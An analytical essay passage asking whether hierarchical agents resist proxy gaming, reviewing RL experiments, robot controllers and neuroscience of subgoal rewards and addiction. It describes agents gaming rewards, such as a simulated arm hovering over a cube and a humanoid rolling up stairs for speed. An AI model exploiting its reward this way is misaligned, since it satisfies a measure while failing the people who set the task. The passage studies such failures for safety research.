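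A flat agent that exploits a mistake in its simulation usually corrects it, because it tries the same behaviour in the real environment, fails, and adds the failure to its training data. In the layered agent, the upper level gives abstract commands, and the system learns what they mean from sequences of real actions. The upper level can issue a command that matches no real sequence, and the simulation may predict a high reward for it. Acting on the command doesn't necessarily add it to the data, so the mistake can persist. Limiting the upper level to a fixed list of commands, each with real examples, avoids this but reduces what the agent can express.

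The subgoal reward also caused problems for the lower-level worker. When the reward was a penalty for distance from the goal, the worker could head for any state that ended the episode, because the penalties stopped there. When the reward was positive and grew as the worker got closer, it avoided states that ended the episode, even when one of them was the goal.

In a Stanford course project on picking up a cube with a simulated robot arm, students had the same problem with dense subgoal rewards, which the worker receives at almost every step. When rewarded for approaching the cube, the arm hovered above it without closing the gripper, and each fix exposed another exploit. A flat agent learned the task quickly from the ordinary reward.

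### Three Atari games

The experiment by Ye and colleagues comes closest to directly testing the claim about gaming, because it includes both a score and a separate measure of progress. In *Kangaroo*, a mother kangaroo has to climb ladders to reach her joey on the top floor, but she also earns points by punching monkeys. Flat agents learned to stay in a corner of the ground floor and punch monkeys.

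To get the agent out of the corner, Ye and colleagues combined several parts:

- Option workers, such as one for climbing and one for dealing with enemies. Each had trained separately in a modified version of the game. Experts chose the modifications and rewards, including 20 points for the climbing worker whenever it reached certain positions.
- A manager that chooses a worker using logic rules supplied by people.
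- An ordinary neural network that learns to play from the screen.
- A gate that mixes the actions from the manager's side with those from the network. A rule favours the manager when time is short or nothing is nearby, and the network when enemies are close and there is plenty of time.

In the first stage, the network learns while the manager and workers help control the game. Ye and colleagues then keep only the network and train it further on the ordinary game score. They call the method H2RL.

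They also tested several agents with parts missing. The flat ones used PPO, a standard policy-gradient method.

| Agent in *Kangaroo* | Average score | Runs that reached the third floor |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, flat | 14,592 | 0% |
| exPPO, flat, with extra data about objects | 14,247 | 0% |
| hPPO, with a learned neural manager | 10,601 | 0% |
| hReason, with the logic manager only | 2,238 | 30% |
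| H2PPO, with the logic manager and the network | 5,351 | 60% |
| Final agent, after removing the manager | 131,842 | Not reported |

The flat PPO agent never reached the second floor, while the agent with the logic manager and the network reached the third floor in most runs. Judged by score alone, however, the flat agent would look much better.

Layering alone did not help here. A two-level agent with a learned manager still stayed in the corner. The agents that climbed had a manager whose rules came from people who knew the goal was at the top. Extra data about objects made no difference to the flat agent, so the advantage came from knowing how to use that data. Even the rules were not very effective when the manager played without the network.

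The continuous version of the game, in which actions can vary smoothly, is a partial exception. The agent with a learned manager scored 19,854 on average, compared with 1,785 for flat PPO and 84,665 for the full method. The standard deviation of the learned-manager agent's score was almost as large as its average, and Ye and colleagues report no floor rates for this version, so it is unclear if the extra points came from climbing.

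The results in the other games were also mixed. In *Donkey Kong*, the learned manager scored 418 and the logic manager 905, both well below flat PPO's 4,536, while the final agent averaged 216,793. In *Seaquest*, the final agent scored 4,759 to flat PPO's 3,247, but it did worse than flat PPO before the second stage of training.

The final agent in *Kangaroo* is a flat network that kept the benefit of its early guidance, much as the shadow agent learned from a layered agent's experience. The effect is clearer in a variant that used DQN, another standard learning method. Ye and colleagues recorded data from the logic manager's play and trained a flat DQN agent on it. This agent reached the fourth floor in every run and scored 114,665, while an ordinary DQN agent scored 14,822 and never left the ground floor. At least in this game, the layers helped during training but were not needed afterwards.

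The study did not include a flat agent with the experts' reward for climbing. Such an agent could get the same 20 points at the same positions, and practise from the same varied starting points, without a manager. If it also left the corner, the benefit would come entirely from the extra knowledge. The training budgets may also have differed. Ye and colleagues list 40 million steps in the settings for both options and agents. If each of the five *Kangaroo* workers used that many, the guided agent benefited from another 200 million steps of practice.

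### Was the corner a loophole or a dead end?

Judged by score alone, the flat agents were stuck rather than gaming the score. The final agent earned about nine times as many points, and the DQN results suggest that those points came from climbing, so the game's score didn't need fixing.

This is only part of the explanation, because climbing earned fewer points at first. The agent with the manager and the network reached the third floor in 60 percent of runs but scored barely a third of the points earned in the corner. Another guided agent, which used the C51 method, reached the fourth floor in every run and scored 8,193, while its unguided version scored 13,854 on the ground floor. An agent in the corner would have had to give up points for some time before climbing became worthwhile.

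The discount factor complicates the comparison further. Ye and colleagues used 0.99, which makes a steady point per step worth 100 in total. Suppose climbing earns nothing for 300 steps and then nine points per step forever. Those points would be worth 900 if they started at once, but the delay reduces their value to about 44. The corner would then give a higher discounted return, which is what the agent was trained to maximise. With these numbers, climbing is better only if it starts earning points within about 218 steps.

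The final agent didn't return to the corner when it trained on the ordinary score, which is consistent with the flat agents having been in a local optimum. But this result doesn't show which routine has the higher discounted return from the start of the game. Ye and colleagues could find out by calculating that return for both agents, using the discount and the exact rewards from training.

### What 30 runs can establish

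Ye and colleagues measured the floor rates over five seeds, with six runs for each. A seed is the starting point for the random numbers in an experiment, and changing it normally produces a different trained agent. The flat agents had no successes in 30 runs. This doesn't mean that their true success rate is zero. If it were 10 percent, the chance of seeing no successes in 30 independent runs would be

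0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

A rate of 10 percent is therefore only just ruled out at the usual 5 percent level, and the exact limit is 9.5 percent.

This limit holds only if the runs are independent, but six runs of the same trained agent are likely to resemble each other. In the extreme case, each agent either always climbs or never does, so the 30 runs amount to five observations and the limit rises to about 45 percent. If runs from the same seed have a correlation of 0.5, the 30 runs give about as much information as eight or nine independent ones, and the limit is about 30 percent.

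Even so, the difference between flat PPO and the agent with the manager and network holds up. The latter's 60 percent success rate varied by only 10 percentage points between seeds, too little for any seed to have had no successes. All five of its seeds therefore produced some climbing, while none of the five flat PPO seeds did. If the method made no difference, a split this extreme in the same direction would occur by chance one time in 252.

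The evidence that adding the network improved on the logic manager is weaker. Nine successes in 30 runs are compatible with a true success rate of 15 to 49 percent, and 18 in 30 with a rate of 41 to 77 percent. These ranges overlap, and allowing for similarity between runs would widen them.

The same arithmetic applies to a claim that a layered agent never games its reward. Ruling out a gaming rate above 1 percent takes about 300 independent runs with no gaming. Since repeated runs of one trained agent add little, a designer with a fixed budget should usually train more agents and run each fewer times.

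## Checking the claim on robots

Engineers built robot controllers in layers long before anyone asked whether layers reduce gaming. They did so mainly because a robot has to correct a push on a motor within milliseconds but can take seconds to choose where to go.

Large machines such as telescopes often drive their motors with three nested loops. The outer loop compares the telescope's position with the intended one and turns the error into a reference speed. The middle loop compares the reference speed with the measured speed and sets a reference current, and the inner loop adjusts the voltage until the motor draws that current. When a gust of wind slows the telescope, the middle loop raises the current before the telescope falls far behind its intended position.

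This cascade is a hierarchy of reference signals, like the car's gap and speed loops. It can't game a score because it doesn't learn from one. *PCT and Beyond* (2016), which argues for wider use of perceptual control theory, notes that feedback is everywhere at the lowest levels of robot control but that hierarchical control is much less common.

### Brooks's parallel layers

Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, used layers differently. His robot's bottom layer keeps it from touching things, the next makes it wander, and a third picks distant places and steers the robot toward them. All three run at once. A higher layer takes over by replacing a signal in a lower one with its own for a set time. The lower layer has no information about the higher one, so if the higher layer fails, the robot still avoids obstacles.

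A higher layer usually replaces a lower layer's command instead of setting its target, so this is mostly not a hierarchy of reference signals. The route planner in the third layer comes closer, since it sends headings down to a module that avoids obstacles. That module adds the pull of the heading to the push of nearby objects, but it doesn't measure the robot's actual heading and correct the error.

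The robot could get stuck when faulty sonar readings placed a goal behind a wall, because the pull of the goal and the push of the wall roughly cancelled out. Another module then detected that it was idle and started a search for a new goal. The robot judged whether it had reached a goal by adding up its movements, which did not account for wheel slip.

*Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines* (Merel, Botvinick and Wayne, 2019), a review of layered control, distinguishes Brooks's approach from one in which a high level gives a low level a goal that also serves as the low level's training signal. The review lists six design principles with benefits such as faster learning, reusable skills and more efficient planning, but it does not list resistance to gaming as a benefit.

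### Robots built as stacks of loops

A few researchers have built physical robots to Powers's plan. Barter and Yin (2021), in *Achieving natural behavior in a robot using neurally inspired hierarchical perceptual control*, describe a four-legged robot with 12 joints and four levels of control:

1. the torque at each joint
2. the speed of each joint
3. the position and tilt of the body, and the position of the feet
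4. the direction and distance to a target location

Each level's error sets the references for the level below, about 230 times a second. Barter and Yin tuned the gains by hand, chose the target locations and did no training. The robot fell in 7 of 48 sessions on loose rocks and in 3 of 25 on piled rocks. When they switched off the loop that controls the body's forward tilt, the robot's steps gradually tipped it over to one end. Switching the loop back on levelled the robot again. They did not compare the robot with a flat controller.

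The robot has no camera, so its top level estimates the distance to the target from the movements of its legs. Barter and Yin report that the robot got close to every target in the sessions they recorded, but the distances they report come from its internal signals. If its feet slipped on the rocks, the estimate could reach zero while the robot was still short of the target. An overhead camera would have measured the actual distance.

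Barter and Yin also argue that policies trained on rewards cope badly with disturbances. This is too broad, because Merel and colleagues describe a flat policy for simulated walking that handled random terrain and pushes from a person.

Matić, Valerjev and Gomez-Marin (2021), in *Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm*, tested Powers's models on reaching and tracking. Their robot arm moved like a human arm in several ways. For example, its speed rose and fell in a smooth bell-shaped curve during straight reaches, and on curved paths its speed depended on the curvature as it does in human movement.

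Neither robot learned from a reward, so neither experiment could measure proxy gaming.

### A humanoid trained on human motion

Hansen, S V and colleagues (2025) trained a layered agent on rewards and compared it with a flat one in *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers*. Both agents controlled a simulated humanoid with 56 joints. In the layered agent, Puppeteer, the upper level receives camera images and sends the lower level a reference motion at every step. The reference motion specifies where the head, hands and feet should be over the next few steps, and the lower level moves the joints to match.

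The researchers first trained the lower level to follow 836 motion-capture recordings of people's movements. They then froze it and trained the upper level on the reward for each task. Both levels act at every step, so any advantage must come from something other than exploring in longer stretches.

The flat agent, TD-MPC2, learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan a few steps ahead. Puppeteer uses the same algorithm at both levels. Three of the eight tasks (standing, walking and running) did not use a camera, and the other five were courses that did. On the courses, the reward was proportional to forward speed, and an episode ended if anything except a foot touched the floor. Without that rule, the flat agent's behaviour became highly unrealistic.

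The two agents earned similar rewards on every task except the stairs, where the flat agent earned more. To compare how they moved, Hansen and colleagues showed each of 46 students ten pairs of short clips, two pairs per course, and asked which clip in each pair looked more natural and human-like.

| Course | Task reward | Preferred flat agent | Equal | Preferred Puppeteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
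| Corridor | Similar | 0 | 2 | 90 |
| Hurdles | Similar | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Walls | Similar | 1 | 2 | 89 |
| Gaps | Similar | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Stairs | Flat agent higher | 1 | 5 | 86 |
| All | | 2 | 9 | 449 |

Puppeteer won 97.6 percent of the 460 judgements. These cover only ten pairs of clips, so they show that people agreed about those clips more than how consistently each agent moves that way. In a separate measurement on the hurdles, Puppeteer's torso averaged 96 cm in height and the flat agent's averaged 86 cm, which is consistent with the judgements.

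On the stairs, the flat agent learned to "roll" up instead of walking. It scored higher on the proxy, forward speed, but worse in people's judgement, which was not used in training. Hansen and colleagues call this reward hacking, and it fits the definition. On the other four courses, the two ways of moving earned nearly the same reward, and the flat agent learned one that people disliked.

This is a mild form of proxy gaming because the humanoid still covers the ground, whereas the boat in the lagoon never finished its race. The humanoid's designers cared about how it moved but left that out of the reward. The consequences could be worse on a physical robot. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues warn in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022) that agents with incomplete rewards often learn movements that a real machine cannot physically perform.

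The results on those four courses also come close to a fair test, because the agents had about the same proxy score. The layered agent did much better on something people wanted. But Hansen and colleagues did not repeat the preference study at different strengths of optimisation, and the agents differed in other ways besides layering.

### Human data or layers?

Puppeteer's lower level was trained on human movements for 10 million steps, and people then judged the agent on how human it looked. The flat agent was trained without human data, so the result could come from the data, the layers or both.

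The paper's ablations, experiments that remove or change one part at a time, don't separate these causes. Training the lower level on fewer clips made it worse at following reference motions, and so did leaving out either the recorded data or fresh practice. Replacing planning with a simpler learned policy at either level hurt performance on the tasks. Hansen and colleagues did not give the flat agent the motion clips or train a two-level agent without them.

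Escontrela and colleagues provide part of the missing comparison. They added a style reward, based on a few seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd, to a four-legged robot's ordinary task reward. Their physical robot changed gait naturally and used energy efficiently, without a separate level for tracking reference motions.

*Adaptive Control Strategy for Quadruped Robots in Actuator Degradation Scenarios* (2023) explains how such a reward works. A second network, the discriminator, learns to output 1 for recorded movements and −1 for the agent's own. The agent gets a higher reward when the discriminator can't easily distinguish the agent's movements from the recorded ones. *PALo* (2025), another study of four-legged robots, describes this approach as an alternative to complicated hand-written rewards, which agents may exploit.

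| | Without motion data | With motion data |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Odd movement in the simulated humanoid | Natural gaits in the real robot of Escontrela and colleagues |
| Layered | Some human-like features in the hand-built arm of Matić and colleagues | Natural movement in Puppeteer |

The four results come from different bodies and different measures, so comparing them can't settle the question. They do show that an agent can learn natural movement from motion data without Puppeteer's layers. The arm result also suggests that well-designed loops can produce some human-like features without such data, although the arm's loops did not learn from a reward.

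Layers might still make the data harder to override. Suppose a flat agent earns 1 point for each metre per second of speed and up to 1 point for style. Walking at 2 m/s with perfect style earns 3 points, while rolling at 3.5 m/s with no style earns 3.5, so the agent rolls. To make it walk, the designer would have to give style more weight. Puppeteer freezes the lower level, so task reward can't train away its human movements. But the upper level could still send reference motions unlike any in the clips, and its reward doesn't discourage this.

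Testing two more agents would help separate the causes. One is TD-MPC2, a flat agent, with a style reward learned from the same 836 clips. The other is a two-level agent whose lower level never practised on human motion. If the flat agent moved as naturally as Puppeteer, the data would be a simpler explanation than the hierarchy.

### Planning towards a goal image

A robot can also plan in layers without training on any reward. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) tested this on a real Franka robot arm. The arm received a picture of the finished task, such as a cup in a new place, and the gripper's final position. It planned with a world model trained on about 130 hours of robot recordings.

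The flat planner works in four steps:

1. It converts the current view and the goal into lists of numbers, called latent states.
2. It generates many possible sequences of actions and predicts the latent state that each would lead to.
3. It picks the sequence that ends closest to the goal.
4. It carries out the first action and plans again.

The layered planner adds a second world model that predicts in longer jumps. An upper planner uses this model to find a route to the goal. The first state on that route becomes the subgoal for a lower planner, which otherwise works like the flat one. Zhang and colleagues also tested both planners with a subgoal chosen by hand, a picture of the grasp.

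| Task | Flat | Layered | Flat, hand-made subgoal | Layered, hand-made subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a cup | 0% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Move a box | 0% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Open or close a drawer | 29% | 71% | Not reported | Not reported |

French Tech Journal's explainer *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes how the flat planner fails with the cup. The gripper goes straight to where the cup should end up and hovers there without moving the cup.

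A simplified measure shows why. Suppose the distance to the goal is the gripper's distance from the target plus the cup's. The gripper starts 30 cm from the target and the cup 40 cm, for a total of 70. Moving the gripper straight to the target cuts the total to 40. Fetching the cup first raises it to 80, because the gripper has to move 40 cm from the target to reach the cup. The total can fall to 0 only after that, as the gripper carries the cup to the target. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead therefore moves the gripper straight to the target without the cup.

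The planner is stuck rather than gaming, because delivering the cup would reduce the measured distance further, to 0. Its behavior resembles gaming because the gripper reduces that distance without doing the job. The layered planner doesn't get stuck because its upper level plans far enough ahead to find the detour.

When the flat planner was given a hand-made subgoal, a picture of the grasp, it did as well as the layered one. The upper level finds useful subgoals without a person and recovers most of the benefit of hand-made ones. Using a larger flat model did not have the same effect. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, a flat model with 98 million parameters succeeded 15 percent of the time on the longest version, while a layered model with 94 million succeeded 61 percent of the time.

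Robots can also succeed without explicit subgoals. π0.5-DROID, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into joint movements, moved the cup in 68 percent of trials and the box in 36 percent. It had about 77 times as much training data and an extra camera on the wrist, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of layers.

### When the subgoal is wrong

Zhang and colleagues describe two ways the upper planner can fail. Its plan may not lead to the goal, or the plan may be sound but begin with a subgoal that the lower planner can't reach without another detour. Which failure is more likely depends on how many numbers the upper planner uses to describe a stretch of movement. It couldn't form a valid plan with very few numbers, but it proposed subgoals that were harder to reach when it used many. Four numbers worked best for the arm.

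The lower planner measures only its distance from the subgoal, so it pursues a bad subgoal just as it would a good one. Both planners start afresh at every step, so the upper one can choose a different subgoal. This helps if the search happened to return a poor subgoal, but if the world model is wrong, the same mistake is likely to recur. Six of the 27 combinations of starting position and goal failed in all five trials. Zhang and colleagues attribute most failures to imprecise perception, such as errors in judging depth, and to near misses. They suggest that feedback from the lower planner could help the upper one choose better subgoals.

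The paper's 95 percent range for the layered planner's success rate with the cup is 55 to 82 percent. That treats all 50 trials as independent, although repeated trials of the same combination nearly always gave the same result. Counting the 50 trials as only ten, with seven successes, widens the range to about 35 to 93 percent, which still leaves a clear advantage over the flat planner.

*Lifting Ego World Models for Planning and Control*, a recent paper by Wang, Darrell and colleagues, measures performance in a similar way. It pairs a planner that chooses waypoints with a policy that turns them into joint movements for a human-like agent, and reports that planning this way reduced the error in joint positions by a factor of up to 4.7. This shows that the agent matched the intended movements more closely, but not whether it would exploit a faulty goal.

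None of these physical-robot studies measured proxy gaming. Researchers could measure it with the Franka arm by scoring each planner through a single camera, placed so that a cup held in mid-air appears to be standing on the target. They could then count how often the flat and layered planners stop with the cup still in the air. The layered planner might do this more often because it is better at picking up the cup.

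## Checking the claim against the brain

People who favour layered agents often point to the brain. Someone making coffee works through subtasks, such as boiling water and adding milk, and each subtask consists of smaller movements. If layers like these prevented proxy gaming, people would seldom chase a subgoal or a reward signal at the expense of what it stands for. There are no flat human brains to compare with layered ones in a controlled experiment, but we can still check whether layers are enough to prevent proxy gaming in people.

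### How a brain might reward subgoals

*Hierarchically organized behavior and its neural foundations* (Botvinick, Niv and Barto, 2009) made the proposal that started much of this research. The proposal builds on an influential theory of dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons. In this theory, brief rises and falls in dopamine represent a reward prediction error, the gap between how well things are going and how well the animal expected them to go. A positive error strengthens the action that preceded it, and a negative error weakens it.

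An agent with options also has to keep track of which option is running, store a policy and a set of values for each one, and compute errors about subgoals as well as about the overall reward. Botvinick and colleagues matched these requirements to parts of the brain. They suggested, for example, that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, holds the current option, and that the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, holds the option's values.

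Their simulations also show that subgoals can make an agent perform worse. An agent had to cross four rooms, joined by doorways, to reach a goal. Options that led to the doorways helped it learn faster. Botvinick and colleagues then opened a shortcut between two of the rooms. An agent that could take only single steps usually learned to use the shortcut, and averaged 9.7 steps to the goal. An agent that also had the doorway options learned to ignore the shortcut and averaged 11.8, although it could have taken the shortcut in single steps. When the options led to windows instead of doorways, the agent learned more slowly than one with no options at all.

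People have similar trouble. In a 1942 study, Luchins found that people did worse on word problems if they had first practised on problems that needed a different method. Such a learner is stuck on the old method rather than gaming a proxy.

### The package that jumps

In *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011) tested whether the brain produces separate errors about subgoals. Participants used a joystick to drive a truck to a package and then to a house. On some trials the package jumped before the truck reached it. The researchers chose its new position so that the distance to the package changed but the length of the whole route did not.

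Suppose the truck is 6 steps from the package, and the package is 8 steps from the house. The package then jumps to a point 9 steps from the truck and 5 from the house, so the route is still 14 steps long. With a discount factor of 0.9, a delivery worth 1 has a value of 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.23, both before and after the jump, so a flat agent registers no error. A layered agent also gets a subgoal reward of 1 for reaching the package. The value of that subgoal falls from 0.9⁶ to 0.9⁹, or from about 0.53 to 0.39, which produces a negative subgoal error.

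The researchers looked for such errors in three groups of people:

- Nine people made about 190 deliveries each while electrodes recorded activity at the scalp (EEG). Jumps away from the truck produced a dip in voltage over the middle of the head, compared with jumps that left the distance to the package unchanged. Ordinary bad news about rewards produces a similar dip.
- Thirty people did the task in a brain scanner (fMRI). Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that often responds to setbacks, rose with the size of the increase in distance. This held after the researchers allowed for how far the package had moved across the screen.
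- Another 14 people saw the package jump towards the truck. Activity rose in the right nucleus accumbens, part of a deeper structure called the striatum that often responds to unexpected rewards.

A flat agent could produce the same signals if it found picking up the package rewarding in itself. To check this, Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues asked 22 people to choose between two packages at different distances. The length of the whole route strongly affected their choices, with an average regression coefficient of −7.6. The distance to the package had a coefficient of −0.16, which was not significantly different from zero. Even when the two routes were similar in length, people did not favour the nearer package.

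People therefore seem to have tracked the subgoal without sacrificing the overall goal to it, as a well-behaved layered agent should. But the task made this easy, because the display showed both distances and participants could see the drawbacks of each choice. The study did not test how subgoal signals affect people who have to learn from experience which choices are worth making.

### Two errors at once

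In the courier task, only one kind of error occurred at a time. *Divide and Conquer* (Diuk, Schapiro and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which two kinds occurred together. In each of 120 trials, 28 people chose one of two casinos and received a target number of points. They then played two of the casino's four slot machines. They won 10 cents if their points reached the target and lost 10 cents otherwise.

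The second machine's result also decided the outcome of the casino, so it could produce two different prediction errors, one for the machine and one for the casino. Suppose a player needs 5 points, gets 4 from the first machine and expects 3 from the second. If the second machine gives 1, that is less than expected, but the player still wins. Activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, correlated with both errors. Diuk and colleagues conclude that the brain can compute more than one prediction error at once, as a layered learner must. EEG recordings in *Surprise-minimization as a solution to the structural credit assignment problem* also suggest that several prediction errors occur together.

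In a follow-up to the courier experiment, *Subgoal- and Goal-related Reward Prediction Errors in Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, Ribas-Fernandes, Shahnazian and colleagues scanned 30 people while the package jumped towards the truck. This time they found no response in the nucleus accumbens. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region that includes the anterior cingulate, rose for this good news just as it had risen for bad news in the earlier study. A signal that rises in both cases may register surprise, but a learner couldn't use it alone to decide whether to repeat an action.

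In a second experiment, with 40 people, the jumps changed both the distance to the package and the length of the whole route. The medial prefrontal cortex responded only to the change in the whole route. This is mildly encouraging for the claim about layers, because the overall goal took precedence when both changed. It also makes the evidence for a subgoal signal that trains behaviour weaker than the 2011 study suggested, and more dependent on responses in the striatum.

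### A preference for opening boxes

The striatum is also where researchers have found a link between subgoal signals and a bias in people's choices. Mas-Herrero, Sescousse and colleagues (2019), in *The contribution of striatal pseudo-reward prediction errors to value-based decision-making*, asked 20 students to collect money from locked boxes. The students chose between two keys with these chances of success:

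| | Key opens its box | Opened box contains money | Chance of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key A | 70% | 30% | 21% |
| Key B | 30% | 70% | 21% |

Opening a box was a subgoal that earned nothing by itself, and the keys paid equally well, so a learner that cared only about money would have no reason to favour either key. The students chose key A 58 percent of the time overall, with the share rising from 54 percent in the first half of the experiment to 62 percent in the second. Eight students clearly preferred key A, and none clearly preferred key B.

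Key B left its box locked more often, and a locked box certainly paid nothing, so a desire to settle the outcome sooner would not explain why people preferred key A. Another 19 people developed the same bias when the researchers replaced the keys and boxes with arbitrary symbols, so the preference was not simply due to people liking to open locks. In the scanner, students whose striatum responded more strongly to subgoal errors than to errors about money tended to have a stronger preference for key A.

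The students gave up nothing by following this preference, so it wasn't proxy gaming. Mas-Herrero and colleagues did not test whether people would give up money to open more boxes. The preference still differs from the choices in the courier task, where people ignored the distance to the subgoal. One plausible reason is that couriers could see the whole route, while the students had to learn the value of each key by trial and error. A layered learner that has to learn values this way may come to value a subgoal for its own sake.

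### Addiction as proxy failure

Addiction is a much more harmful failure. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a case of "proxy failure", its term for the tendency of a proxy to diverge from its goal once a system starts to optimise it. The paper's first example is Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials paid a bounty for rat tails to reduce the number of rats. Residents cut off tails and let the rats go, and some bred rats for the bounty.

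The residents knew what they were doing, but John and colleagues argue that proxy failure can happen without anyone intending it. It requires only a regulator that uses a proxy to reward or select among agents. In their account of addiction, the regulator is the person as a whole, the agents are plans and habits that compete for influence in the brain, and the proxy is bursts of dopamine. A burst normally follows something that turned out better than expected, so strengthening the plan or habit that led there makes sense. A drug that directly raises dopamine strengthens drug-taking in the same way, whether or not it did the person any good.

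*It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making* (Sacco, 2024), a commentary on that article, stresses that dopamine is a learning signal, not a measure of pleasure. Its function is to help the brain estimate the net benefit of an action. Sacco argues that this worked in the resource-limited environments where the system evolved, but that modern products can raise dopamine without providing the benefit.

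Drugs therefore differ somewhat from the boat in the lagoon, which earned genuine points. A drug changes the signal the brain uses to learn what things are worth, so taking one is closer to tampering with a sensor.

Sacco also points out that bodies regulate many needs at once rather than maximising a single quantity, and adjust their set points as conditions change, much like the agents in homeostatic reinforcement learning. People therefore have both layered goals and set points to maintain, yet some still become addicted.

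### How a hierarchy can amplify a drug

Many people who have been addicted for a long time want to quit and don't rate the drug highly, but keep taking it. Keramati and Gutkin (2013), in *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, propose that the brain's layered control is itself part of the cause.

The model represents the same choice, such as whether to seek food or a drug, at several levels, from abstract plans at the top to movements at the bottom. These levels correspond roughly to a series of brain circuits running from the ventral striatum to the dorsolateral striatum. Dopamine pathways link each circuit to the next, so what one level learns can guide the level below.

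This arrangement speeds up learning. The top level treats a long sequence of actions as a single step, so it soon learns what the sequence is worth. Lower levels have many more actions to evaluate. When a sequence ends, each lower level therefore learns from the value one level up:

error = value one level up + D − value at this level

The level then changes its own value by a fraction of the error. D is the drug's direct effect on dopamine, and for food it is zero. Learning stops when the error reaches zero, which happens when

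value at this level = value one level up + D

For food, every level therefore settles on the same value. For a drug, each level settles on a value D higher than the level above it, so the differences add up from the top level to the bottom.

Suppose there are five levels, the reward is worth 10 and D is 4. After a while, a punishment of 16 starts to follow the reward. Leaving aside any direct effect of the drug on the top level, the values settle as follows:

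| Level | Food, then punishment | Drug | Drug, then punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (abstract plans) | −6 | 10 | −6 |
| 2 | −6 | 14 | −2 |
| 3 | −6 | 18 | 2 |
| 4 | −6 | 22 | 6 |
| 5 (movements) | −6 | 26 | 10 |

The top level correctly gives the punished drug a negative value, but the bottom level still gives it a high positive one. With these numbers, a flat learner would make a much smaller error because it would add D only once. It would value the punished drug at −2, which is too high but still low enough for it to refuse the drug.

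The bottom level's mistake matters only if that level controls behaviour. In the model, control goes to whichever level has the least uncertain value estimates. Early on this is the top level, because it learns fastest. But it represents the world coarsely, so with long practice the lower levels become more precise and take over. Someone who suffers a bad consequence early is likely to stop, because the top level is still in control and its value for the drug soon turns negative. After long use, the same consequence may have little effect. This matches experiments in which animals keep seeking a drug despite punishment only after prolonged use.

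### Evidence for the model

Keramati and Gutkin compare their model with an experiment by Willuhn and colleagues, who measured dopamine in rats over three weeks of cocaine use. A cue associated with cocaine soon began to trigger dopamine release in the ventral striatum. In the dorsolateral striatum, the response appeared only after extensive training, and it did not develop if the researchers had damaged the ventral striatum on the same side of the brain. The model reproduces both results. When Keramati and Gutkin cut the links between levels in the simulation, the response at the lower levels also fell sharply, because the drug's effect could no longer accumulate.

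Keramati and Gutkin's model also fits an experimental result that an earlier theory of addiction does not. Animals that already associate one cue with cocaine learn little about a second cue presented alongside the first. The values in the model level off, so once the first cue fully predicts the drug's effect, the animal has nothing more to learn from the second. The earlier theory had a drug's value grow without limit, so an animal could never fully predict cocaine's effect and would keep learning about any new cue that came with it.

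A more demanding test would be to punish rats for taking cocaine after long training. The model predicts that the cue would then push dopamine below its normal level in the ventral striatum while still raising it in the dorsolateral striatum. Keramati and Gutkin note that this prediction assumes the brain treats punishment as negative reward, which is disputed. They also take the hierarchy as given in their simulations and don't claim to explain addiction completely.

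An artificial hierarchy doesn't have to pass values down in this way. A feudal worker, for example, learns only from its subgoal reward, so an error in the manager's reward can't inflate the worker's values. The danger arises when every level learns through a channel that adds the same error each time. The model also suggests that an accurate measure at the top protects an agent only while the top level stays in control. A designer who trains lower levels to take over familiar tasks, perhaps to save computing time, should check that the higher level can still stop them.

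### When the goal itself is a habit

In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the top level assigns the drug the correct value, and the error occurs at lower levels. But getting a drug can take a lot of planning, such as borrowing money or finding a new dealer, which a low-level habit of movement doesn't easily explain.

Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, suggest another way habits could go wrong. Their experiments suggest that habit and planning can work together, with habit selecting a goal and planning working out how to reach it, although psychologists usually treat the two as competitors. Habit takes less mental effort than planning but adapts more slowly.

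Someone who always stops at the same bakery on the way to work may, after moving house, still head there out of habit, planning an efficient new route even though a better bakery is now next door. The planning is flexible, but the goal comes from past rewards. If those rewards came from a faulty proxy, better planning would only make the person more effective at pursuing that proxy. In a layered agent, this kind of gaming would start at the top level, so a check on the lower levels would miss it.

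Past rewards may also determine which goals a person considers. *Habits of thought generate candidate actions for choice* (Morris, Phillips and Cushman, 2016) reports eight experiments, some of them on food choice. An option's general value, learned over many situations, largely determined whether it came to mind. People then chose among the options that came to mind based on their value in the specific situation. Options with a high general value kept coming to mind even when they were unsuitable for the task.

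This arrangement offers some protection because people can reject a bad habitual option when they make the final choice. But they can't choose a good option that never occurs to them. An agent could have the same problem if its upper level picks from a short list of subgoals proposed by a learned system. If that system learned from a faulty proxy, every subgoal on the list may be poor, however well the upper level chooses among them.

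### A fixed teacher inside the brain

If higher levels can't reliably control lower ones, something else must keep most people's goals reasonably stable. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has proposed that the main safeguard is a part of the brain that hardly learns. A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk explains his proposal.

Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem includes the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It starts with little useful knowledge, builds a model of the world and makes plans. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It follows rules largely fixed by evolution and supplies the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem. It also does its own sensory processing. The superior colliculus, for example, detects motion, faces and threats without needing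 the cortex to recognise them first.

This gives a different answer to the question of where an agent's top-level measure comes from. A person's most abstract plans belong to the learning subsystem, so on this view the fixed circuits train even the highest level of planning. Those circuits play much the same part as the inherited variables in Powers's account of reorganisation.

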